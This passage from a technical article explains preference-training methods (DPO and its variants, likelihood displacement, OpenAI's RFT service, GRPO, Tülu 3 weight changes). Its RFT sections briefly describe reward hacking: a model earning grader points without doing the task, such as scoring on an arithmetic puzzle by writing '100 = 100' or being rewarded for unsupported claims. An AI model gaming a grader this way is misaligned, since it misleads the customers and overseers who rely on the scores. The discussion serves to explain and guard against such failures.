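In the first task, GPT-2-large had to complete film reviews from their opening words and make them positive. A sentiment classifier replaced human annotators. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to choose the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could plot the reward each method reached against its divergence from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Since both methods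 have the same objective, that version of PPO must have failed to reach the optimum, so the result may reflect the difficulty of running PPO well as much as the merits of DPO.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell much more sharply than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

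GPT-4's verdicts depended on how the researchers phrased the question, as a direct comparison of DPO and PPO summaries showed.

| Judge | Share preferring DPO's summary to PPO's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, asked also to consider conciseness | 54% |
| People | 58% |

PPO wins with the first question. The researchers used the second for their main results because it produced judgments closer to people's. That seems reasonable, but DPO's four-point lead over PPO is small compared with the seven-point change from rewording the question. People agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons.

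For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes too much computation for everyday use. But this task had no working PPO baseline, because the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia model. They used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

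The judge, GPT-4, was also fairly lenient about facts. When a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, the DPO model wrote that African Americans were then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States, and rambled until it hit the length limit. The dataset's answer asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer because it contained more detailed information.

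### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen answer less likely. In the worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 3. If they had instead fallen by 2 and 7, the difference would still be 5, the margin 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the chosen answer would be only about a seventh as likely as before training. The probability lost by both answers would have gone to other answers that were never compared.

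This happens often. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's conversations, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as the training pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

Some displacement is harmless, and some is even correct. In the three-answer example, about 73% of people would choose B over A, but the exact optimum still lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better than both. Declines are also to be expected more generally, because the log-ratio averaged over answers drawn from the reference model is always zero or negative (−0.33 in the example). When the pairs come from the reference model itself, any change to the policy therefore makes a typical answer in the dataset less likely. Whether this does harm depends on where the probability goes.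 Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They found the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting, where the model had to reply to a statement with a single token to indicate whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred reply, then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place.

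Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely, as a toy model shows. Suppose that part of each word's score is its position on a scale of negativity multiplied by an internal number that depends on the prompt. "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training can raise "No" relative to "Never" by lowering the internal number. If that number falls by 1, the score of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If the probabilities were 0.80 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.51, 0.02 and 0.47. The loss falls because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but the model now outputs "Yes" almost half of the time.

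Real models represent words with thousands of numbers instead of one, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues has the same structure. A training step favors tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two answers are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining difference may have little to do with what made the chosen answer good.

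For longer answers, the researchers derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal vectors over each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. To test it, they trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in groups with low scores the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the decline.

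Safety training can run into the same problem. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each one write two answers to every request, and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was often training the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a tradeoff with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

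Displacement can also hurt performance in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. Few answers to a math problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses will mostly go to wrong ones. A request for an email to a professor has many good answers, which may be why DPO still works well for general instruction following. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

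### Proposed remedies

Razin and colleagues favor filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the problem returned. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is acceptable when a model wrote them but expensive when people did. This advice is compatible with the success of training on low-margin pairs, because the two filters measure different things. Low-margin pairs are those whose answers the implicit rewards barely separate or rank wrongly, whereas the CHES score measures how similarly the model represents the two answers.

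A simpler remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In the worked example, this term would distinguish a rise of 2 from a fall of 2. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, it prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised refusal rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of chosen answers hardly declined with such a term. It didn't include a run without the term, so its results don't show how much the term contributed.

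*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* attributes the problem to the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. The rejected answers should therefore be ones that the model might write. A developer can sample them from the current model or extend the supervised fine-tuning data before DPO to make the rejected answers more likely. This probably helps when the pairs come from another model, but it isn't a complete solution, since the refusal pairs in the experiment by Razin and colleagues came from the models they were training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same explanation but uses a different optimizer, which steers training away from regions where the loss curves sharply.

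A third group of remedies changes the loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) note that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty covers all possible answers or only those in the dataset. Each answer's contribution to the penalty, π log(π / π_ref), is lowest when π is about 37% of π_ref. A penalty over all answers would offset this saving by counting the probability that moves to other answers, but a penalty over only two answers does not, so lowering both of them can be optimal. They show that this will happen whenever some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, which is nearly always true.

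Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect gives each answer its own β, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. If a chosen answer's probability has halved, its β doubles. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. That is encouraging for the theory, but a developer who only wants better summaries has little reason to switch.

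### IPO, KTO and SimPO

DPO also tends to overfit. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true win rate exceeds the rate the model implies. If ten people had judged a pair and seven had picked the same answer, training could stop at a margin that implies a 70% win rate. Most pairs have a single judgment, so the observed rate is 100%, which no finite margin can match. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows, from 0.474 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.018 at a margin of 4.

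In Raheja and Pochhi's form, identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with (margin − 1)². A margin of 2 gives the same loss as a margin of 0, so training has a target margin of 1. The loss still depends only on the margin, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labeled good or bad, rather than on pairs. Its loss function treats good and bad answers differently, based on a psychological theory that people feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO suits a company that has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users but no side-by-side comparisons.

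Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, requiring the chosen answer's average to be higher by a fixed amount. This saves memory and removes a bias towards long answers, but the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### A support assistant trained through OpenAI

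OpenAI's guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (June 2025) demonstrates DPO on the hosted fine-tuning service that the company is now closing. In the example, an invented company called Good Vibes Corp wants its support assistant to sound energetic and friendly.

The guide's code expanded ten customer questions to 500 by asking GPT-4.1 mini for related ones. The same model then answered every question twice, once with an instruction to be an outrageously friendly support agent and once with an instruction to be terse and show no empathy. The code marked the friendly answer as chosen and the terse one as rejected. For a question about when a gadget would arrive, the chosen answer greeted the customer as an "awesome friend" and used several emojis, while the rejected answer was a one-line request for the order number. These pairs have the format of preference data, but no human compared the answers,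 and the company expressed its wishes only through the two instructions.

OpenAI used 400 pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. It again trained GPT-4.1 mini, this time with a plain instruction to act as a customer-support assistant. The run used β = 0.1 and made two passes through the data at eight pairs per step, which took about 100 gradient steps. GPT-4.1 judged the tone of the test answers on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means pleasant and 3 means energetic and friendly. The average rose by 0.45, from 2.525 before training to about 2.98 after.

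One test question asked about upgrading to faster delivery while a package was still being processed. The original model replied that this depended on the store's policies and asked which store. The trained model opened with "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that," said there was a good chance "we" could upgrade the delivery, and asked for the order number. This reply sounds warmer and speaks as the company, but it is also more optimistic about something the model couldn't know. The judge's instructions were almost entirely about tone, so the score can't show whether the answers became less accurate.

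The example doesn't show that DPO was needed, either. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the friendly training answers from a one-sentence instruction, and the company could have kept that instruction in its prompts. Training removes the need to repeat an instruction and may help with a style that is hard to describe, but OpenAI didn't test the trained model against the prompted one. The pairs were also unusually easy because the two answers differed sharply in tone, which probably made displacement less likely than it would be with similar answers.

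OpenAI's guide suggests starting with a β of about 1 for most purposes, though its own example uses a different value. The service accepted values between 0 and 2, and the guide suggests values near 0 for aggressive changes that may have unexpected effects. It also recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for a real project.

The guide also recommends running supervised fine-tuning first, on a subset of the preferred answers, and starting DPO from the resulting model. That model already tends to give the right kind of answer, so DPO can make smaller changes to the weights and is less likely to overfit. Rafailov and colleagues did the same when they had no suitable reference model, so that the reference model might plausibly write the preferred answers. The guide skips this step to keep the demonstration short, so its gain of 0.45 comes from DPO alone.

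## OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) let OpenAI's customers train a reasoning model with a scoring rule they specified. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. RFT was generally available only for o4-mini, a reasoning model released in April 2025.

In the Good Vibes Corp example, DPO needed two finished answers to each question. For RFT, the customer supplied questions and a grader, and o4-mini wrote new answers throughout training.

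### How a job ran

A customer uploaded one file of prompts for training and another for validation. Each row held a prompt and any extra information the grader needed, usually a reference answer the model didn't see. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to the service, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. The limits were 50,000 examples for training and 1,000 for validation. OpenAI screened both files automatically before training.

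At each training step, o4-mini generated several answers to every prompt in a batch. The grader gave each answer a numerical score, and OpenAI's software changed the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training continued until the data ran out or the customer stopped the job.

OpenAI published the log of one step from a real job, the tenth of twenty. The model wrote about 500 answers, with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each. Writing the answers took almost four minutes, updating the weights took almost seven, and testing the model on the validation prompts took nearly two. The step lasted about 12 minutes, so at that rate the job would have taken about four hours.

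The average reward was 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.68 on the validation prompts. These were different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure progress. OpenAI recommends watching the validation average because the validation prompts stay the same, while the training prompts change from step to step. In this job, however, the validation average came from only 20 answers, so changing one answer's score from 0 to 1 would have raised it by 0.05.

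At each validation, OpenAI saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and kept the three with the highest validation reward. Customers could also pause a job, test the latest version and resume. But if o4-mini had found a way to earn points without doing the task, selecting by reward would have kept the checkpoints that did so most successfully. OpenAI therefore advises customers to look at answers to a representative set of prompts before they deploy a trained model.

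After training, OpenAI tested the model for harmful answers in 13 categories, such as threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers failed in any category, OpenAI blocked the model's deployment and told the customer which categories it had failed.

### Programs and models as graders

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with a reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Others measure how similar two texts are, run a Python program the customer wrote, or use a language model to assign a score. A customer could also combine several graders with an arithmetic formula.

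Microsoft sells the same kind of training for OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for that service, includes a puzzle in which the model must replace the question marks with arithmetic signs:

1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100

The reference solution adds the numbers from 1 to 7 and then adds 8 × 9. But 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9 also makes 100, and a grader that requires an exact match with the reference would score it 0. A short program could accept both answers by calculating the result, but it must also check that the digits from 1 to 9 appear in order, or the model could score 1 by writing "100 = 100".

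Using a program like this to score answers during training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It avoids the errors that a reward model makes when it generalizes from a limited set of judgments, but it only works for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is good, such as math problems with known results, code with tests and the extraction of names or dates from documents. In an email to a professor, a program can check only details such as length.

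RFT with an exact-match or Python grader is a hosted form of RLVR. With a language model as the grader, RFT is closer to the AI feedback that can replace labelers in RLHF, except that the grader scores one answer at a time rather than choosing between two. *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends programs and exact matches as the default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible. But they are limited in what they can check. On Microsoft's service, a Python grader has no network access, so it can't look up a fact online, and it must finish within two minutes.

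### The security questionnaire

OpenAI's main example combines exact-match grading with a model's judgment. An invented company called Copernicus receives security questionnaires from other businesses, and o4-mini has to answer them according to Copernicus's written policy. Each answer has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation.

The reward is

R = 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

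The label score is 1 if the label matches the reference and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores the explanation from 0 to 1. Its instructions contain the policy, a description of five quality levels and several scored example answers.

One question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". OpenAI uses this question for validation, but suppose it were a training prompt and o4-mini wrote the following four answers. Each explanation has the score that OpenAI's instructions assign to it.

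| Label | Explanation | Label score | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review | Stored data is encrypted, but someone needs to confirm encryption in transit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs review | Data is not encrypted in transit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Stored data is encrypted, but someone needs to confirm encryption in transit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No | Data is not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

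A correct label with a false explanation gets the same reward as a wrong label with a good explanation. An average reward of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous, but OpenAI also reported each grader's average, so the customer could see which part was failing.

A more serious flaw in OpenAI's example is that the training prompts contain only the questions, while the policy appears only in the grader's instructions. The model would have to guess what the policy contains and learn from the scores whether it had guessed correctly. OpenAI advises using RFT only if experts agree on the answers when they have the same information as the model, and no expert could answer these questions without the policy. The labels are also unbalanced. Four of the six are "yes" and none is "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would get two thirds of them right. OpenAI presents the six examples only as an illustration.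 A real project would put the policy in the prompt and include questions whose answer is "no".

### From scores to weights

OpenAI says it updates the weights with a policy-gradient method but hasn't published the exact algorithm. Every policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by that answer's advantage. InstructGPT's training used a value model to calculate the advantages.

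Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt instead. This makes the value model unnecessary. OpenAI may use something different, but GRPO shows how such an update can work. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the answers in a group, the advantage of answer i is

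Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The rewards in the example are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.354, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The two middle answers don't contribute to it, but their probabilities may still change because all answers depend on the same weights. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping and penalizes divergence from a reference model.

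Every token in an answer, including those in the chain of thought, receives that answer's advantage, so thousands of tokens of reasoning can share one number. If o4-mini reached the right label through a bad argument, the update would make the bad argument more likely too.

When all four answers score 0 or all four score 1, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This fits OpenAI's rule that RFT can't help a model that always fails at a task or already gets the maximum score. A model that rarely succeeds can still improve, but it will learn nothing from most of its groups of answers, as the table below shows for a pass/fail grader.

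| Chance that an answer passes | Groups of 4 with both passes and failures | Groups of 16 with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 4% | 15% |

Partial credit makes ties less common, but it can also reward unsupported claims. Suppose one answer has the label "yes" and claims that Copernicus encrypts data both in storage and in transit. The policy doesn't support the claim about transit, yet OpenAI's instructions give this explanation 0.5, so the answer's reward is 0.25. If the other three answers score 0, this answer has an advantage of +1.73, which is higher than the perfect answer had in the first group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the best answer in a group of poor answers can get as large an advantage as the best answer in a good group.

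A customer could prevent this by multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. The unsupported claim would then get 0 because its label is wrong, and the model would learn nothing from the group. But in the first group, the rewards would become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and training would make the two half-right answers less likely along with the worst one. Microsoft warns that rewards that are too sparse or uniform give a weak signal, so multiplying the scores could slow down learning early in training.

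Lucky guesses cause a different problem. With three labels to choose from, a random guess is right a third of the time. If the model guesses all four answers and the grader checks only the label, about 79% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers. The software would then update the weights for most groups based on differences in luck. OpenAI advises customers to make guessing harder, for instance by splitting the classes into subclasses or asking for an open-ended answer.

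### Compared with RLHF and DPO

In RLHF and DPO, people can show what they want by choosing between answers, without explaining their choices. An RFT customer has to specify what a good answer is, so the standard is easier to inspect and correct. If Copernicus decided that unsupported claims should score 0, it could edit one line of the grader's instructions. InstructGPT's developers would have had to collect new comparisons to change what their reward model had learned.

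No one needs to judge answers during an RFT job, although people may write the reference answers. Microsoft has described its version as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in an announcement, which is misleading because the scores come from a program or a prompted model.

RFT can also start with much less data than InstructGPT's reward model or a full DPO project needs. OpenAI says even dozens of high-quality examples can be meaningful. This is partly because the model produces many answers to each prompt and the grader scores them all. The comparison is a bit unfair because OpenAI's RFT figure is for a first trial, while its DPO figure is for a full project.

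Like PPO, RFT trains on-policy, so it must generate and grade new answers during training, which makes a run slower and more expensive than standard DPO. OpenAI says RFT jobs tend to take longer than SFT or DPO jobs, and Microsoft automatically pauses a job when its training and grading costs reach $5,000.

Developers can use RLHF and DPO on ordinary language models, but OpenAI offered RFT only for reasoning models. RFT also gave customers less control over how far training moved the model from its starting point. RLHF and OpenAI's DPO service both let developers adjust this through β. Microsoft's documentation lists RFT settings such as the number of passes through the data, the amount of reasoning and the computation spent on exploring answers, but none equivalent to β. To get a smaller change, a customer would have had to stop training earlier or adjust a setting such as the step size.

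### Whether RFT aligns a model with preferences

One could reasonably say that RFT has little to do with human preferences and instead improves a skill, which the grader tests. OpenAI recommends it for tasks such as diagnosing patients from their history and medical guidelines or finding relevant passages in case law, and only if qualified experts would independently reach the same answer. InstructGPT's task would have been a poor fit by that standard, since its labelers often disagreed. In its June 2025 guide to choosing a method, OpenAI recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, and RFT for complex tasks with measurable results.

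But a grader can also be a model prompted with whatever criteria the customer chooses. OpenAI lists style and safety among the objectives RFT can serve. The judge that scored friendliness from 0 to 4 for Good Vibes Corp could have been used as an RFT grader almost unchanged, and RFT would then have trained the model directly to raise that score.

Even the questionnaire's answers depend partly on preference. For example, the policy doesn't settle whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. OpenAI's reference answer sends such questions to a person for review, but a more cautious company might want the answer "no" whenever the policy doesn't give one. Experts at either company could apply their own rule consistently, so both rules would pass OpenAI's test of whether experts agree, even though the choice between them is a matter of preference.

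Microsoft's advice on using RFT for tone is inconsistent. In an April 2026 post, the company calls RFT "not a fit for style or tone" but also suggests model graders for open-ended qualities such as "tone adherence". Microsoft may mean that a model grader can judge tone as part of a larger task, but that a customer who only wants a different tone has cheaper options. It recommends prompts or supervised fine-tuning for that.

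RFT can therefore align a model with a preference, but someone has to describe the preference well enough for a grader to apply it. This is difficult for a quality like friendliness. The friendliness scale gives the top score for several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamation marks, along with clear empathy and an offer of help. Emojis are much easier to produce than empathy, so a model trained on this score might add more of them than customers want. If people compared finished answers instead, their choices could reveal that they had started to find the emojis annoying, even if the instructions didn't mention this. The risk is smaller for a rule such as "say that a question needs review if the policy doesn't answer it", because the description covers almost everything that matters.

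### Reported results

The evidence for how well RFT works is thin and comes mostly from customers and the companies that sold it to them. OpenAI first offered RFT in an alpha program in December 2024. Early testers claimed a 40% improvement over models without fine-tuning, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. The figure is hard to interpret without the task or the starting score. If a model began with 50% of answers correct, a 40% improvement could bring it to 70% if the gain was relative, or 90% if it was in percentage points.

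In May 2025, Microsoft reported a 30% improvement for DraftWise, a legal technology startup that had fine-tuned OpenAI models on its own data for drafting and reviewing contracts. DraftWise is a named customer with a real product, but Microsoft chose to publish this result while promoting the service, and companies rarely advertise failed projects.

A useful test would compare RFT with a carefully written prompt, with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and with a newer model without fine-tuning. Microsoft tells customers to get the best performance they can from prompts before training. People or a separate grader would also need to judge the results, because a higher score from the grader used in training may only mean that the model has learned to produce answers that grader scores highly.

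Independent controlled studies of OpenAI's RFT are hard to find. Outside researchers could submit jobs and test the resulting models, but they couldn't inspect the weights or the algorithm. Research on open models can show whether reinforcement learning with a grader works in general, but not how well OpenAI's version worked on o4-mini.

### The end of the service

RFT was generally available from OpenAI for about a year and a half. OpenAI limited the general release to organizations it had verified, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

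| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews RFT in an alpha program |
| May 2025 | OpenAI releases RFT for o4-mini |
| October 2025 | OpenAI offers RFT for GPT-5 in a private beta |
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces the shutdown of o4-mini |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of self-serve fine-tuning and closes it to organizations that have never used it |
| July 2, 2026 | OpenAI stops new jobs for organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
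| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs |

The January deadline covers all of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, including SFT and DPO. For most RFT customers, the shutdown of o4-mini matters more. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, gave October 23 as the shutdown date for both the original model and customers' fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead as planned. If so, customers without access to the GPT-5 beta lost RFT more than two months before the general deadline. The beta extends access only briefly, since OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for December 11, 2026.

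OpenAI promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it retired their base models. That promise now has little value for customers who are still training. GPT-4.1 mini, the model in the Good Vibes Corp example, is due to shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer who trained it with DPO just before the January 6 deadline could use the result for about a week. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on training them had been wasted. Customers never received the weights, so they can't run these models elsewhere.

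Microsoft appears to be keeping RFT available for longer. It made RFT for o4-mini generally available in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and expanded it to more regions in April 2026, six days before OpenAI announced the model's shutdown. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, it would retire the original o4-mini on October 16, 2026, and close training to new customers on the same day. Existing customers could keep training the model until at least April 16, 2027, and use their fine-tuned versions until October 16, 2027.

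Microsoft also offers RFT for GPT-5. It announced support in late 2025 and moved the feature from preview to general availability in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), though customers still need the company's approval. The June retirement schedule lists February 6, 2027 for the original GPT-5 and gives no separate dates for fine-tuned versions.

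## Tülu 3: what each training stage did to the weights

Tülu 3 is a family of open language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. The institute trained Meta's Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. It published the weights after each stage, so anyone can subtract one set from the next to see what each stage changed.

### The three stages

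The institute first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 prompts with example answers. For DPO, it trained the 8-billion-weight model on roughly 270,000 preference pairs. Various models, including the supervised version of Tülu 3, wrote the answers. GPT-4o rated them, so the pairs mostly record another model's judgments. The last stage used PPO on math problems and on checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

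The institute published these scores for the 8-billion-weight model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate according to a GPT-4 judge | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

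DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT. The last stage, RLVR, trained directly on GSM8K's training problems, but it added only 3.3 points on that benchmark, compared with 8.1 from DPO. The large gain on AlpacaEval may partly reflect similar ratings from two GPT-4 models, since one rated the training pairs and the other judged the test. Safety scores fell during both DPO and RLVR.

Olmo 3, which the institute released in November 2025, keeps the DPO stage in both its Instruct and Think versions. For Think, the institute took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from one with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. A separate research version, RL-Zero, goes straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

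The number of other developers that kept DPO in 2026 is less clear. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, still describe SFT, DPO and RLVR as the typical sequence. But the pipelines they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1's, has no DPO stage. DPO therefore seems to be a standard step that some developers leave out.

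### How many weights changed

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of released models before and after training. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version. Researchers call the unchanged share update sparsity. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in the three models checked, which included both sizes of Tülu 3.

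Even this "sparse" update changed about 1.5 billion weights, or 18.6% of the model's 8 billion. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of its weights changed, and only the normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the model, had almost no changes.

The changes were also close to full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Even a matrix that is mostly zeros can have full rank, such as one with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In Tülu 3, the average rank of DPO's changes was 99.8% of the maximum. When training changes nearly a fifth of a matrix's entries in scattered places, the matrix of changes will almost always have full rank. Rank also counts every direction equally, however small the change in it, so a few directions could still account for most of the effect on behavior.

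The percentages depend on how large a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to an exact comparison, the unchanged share falls to 76.0% for the smaller Tülu 3 and 87.6% for the larger one. For a math model trained with PPO, it falls from 80.8% to 52.5%.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a fixed tolerance misleads. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has moved about 134 gaps, but it counts as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. For weights above about 0.002, the tolerance makes no difference, because neighboring values are more than 0.00001 apart.

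Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative tolerance small enough to count every change in a stored value. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later applied the older tolerance to two of the same models, so the results can be compared directly.

| Model trained with GRPO | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |

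Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged in the models they measured, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. With the better measurement, RLVR still changes fewer weights than SFT, but it doesn't always leave most of them unchanged. The two lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of one model that NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time.

### Training only the changed weights

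Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They ran DPO on the supervised version of Tülu 3 and noted which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the start with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for all the other weights at every step.

The two runs ended with 94.0% of their weights equal within the tolerance of 0.00001. The restricted model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3 for the unrestricted model. A second experiment used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps of a solution. Its two models matched on 90.5% of their weights, and the restricted model scored 72.2 on a math test, against 69.8 for the unrestricted one. The paper reports only one pair of runs for each method, so these differences could be due to chance.

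The 94% figure includes weights that neither run changed, which agree automatically. If DPO again left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released model, then about two thirds of the remaining weights ended at the same value in both runs, which is still substantial agreement.

The method doesn't yet save training, because a developer has to finish an ordinary run to find out which weights to select. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reusing part of the selection across runs. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. A selection reused from one run would therefore miss about 40% of the weights that change in another.

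### Rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 snapshots of the PRIME run and found that 72% of the weights had the same value in every snapshot. They describe these weights as untouched. Training may instead have changed them by amounts too small for the storage format to record.

Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1/32 and 1/16, the values are about 0.000244 apart, so bfloat16 stores a weight of 0.05 as about 0.050049. The next value up is about 0.050293, and any number between the two rounds to the nearer one.

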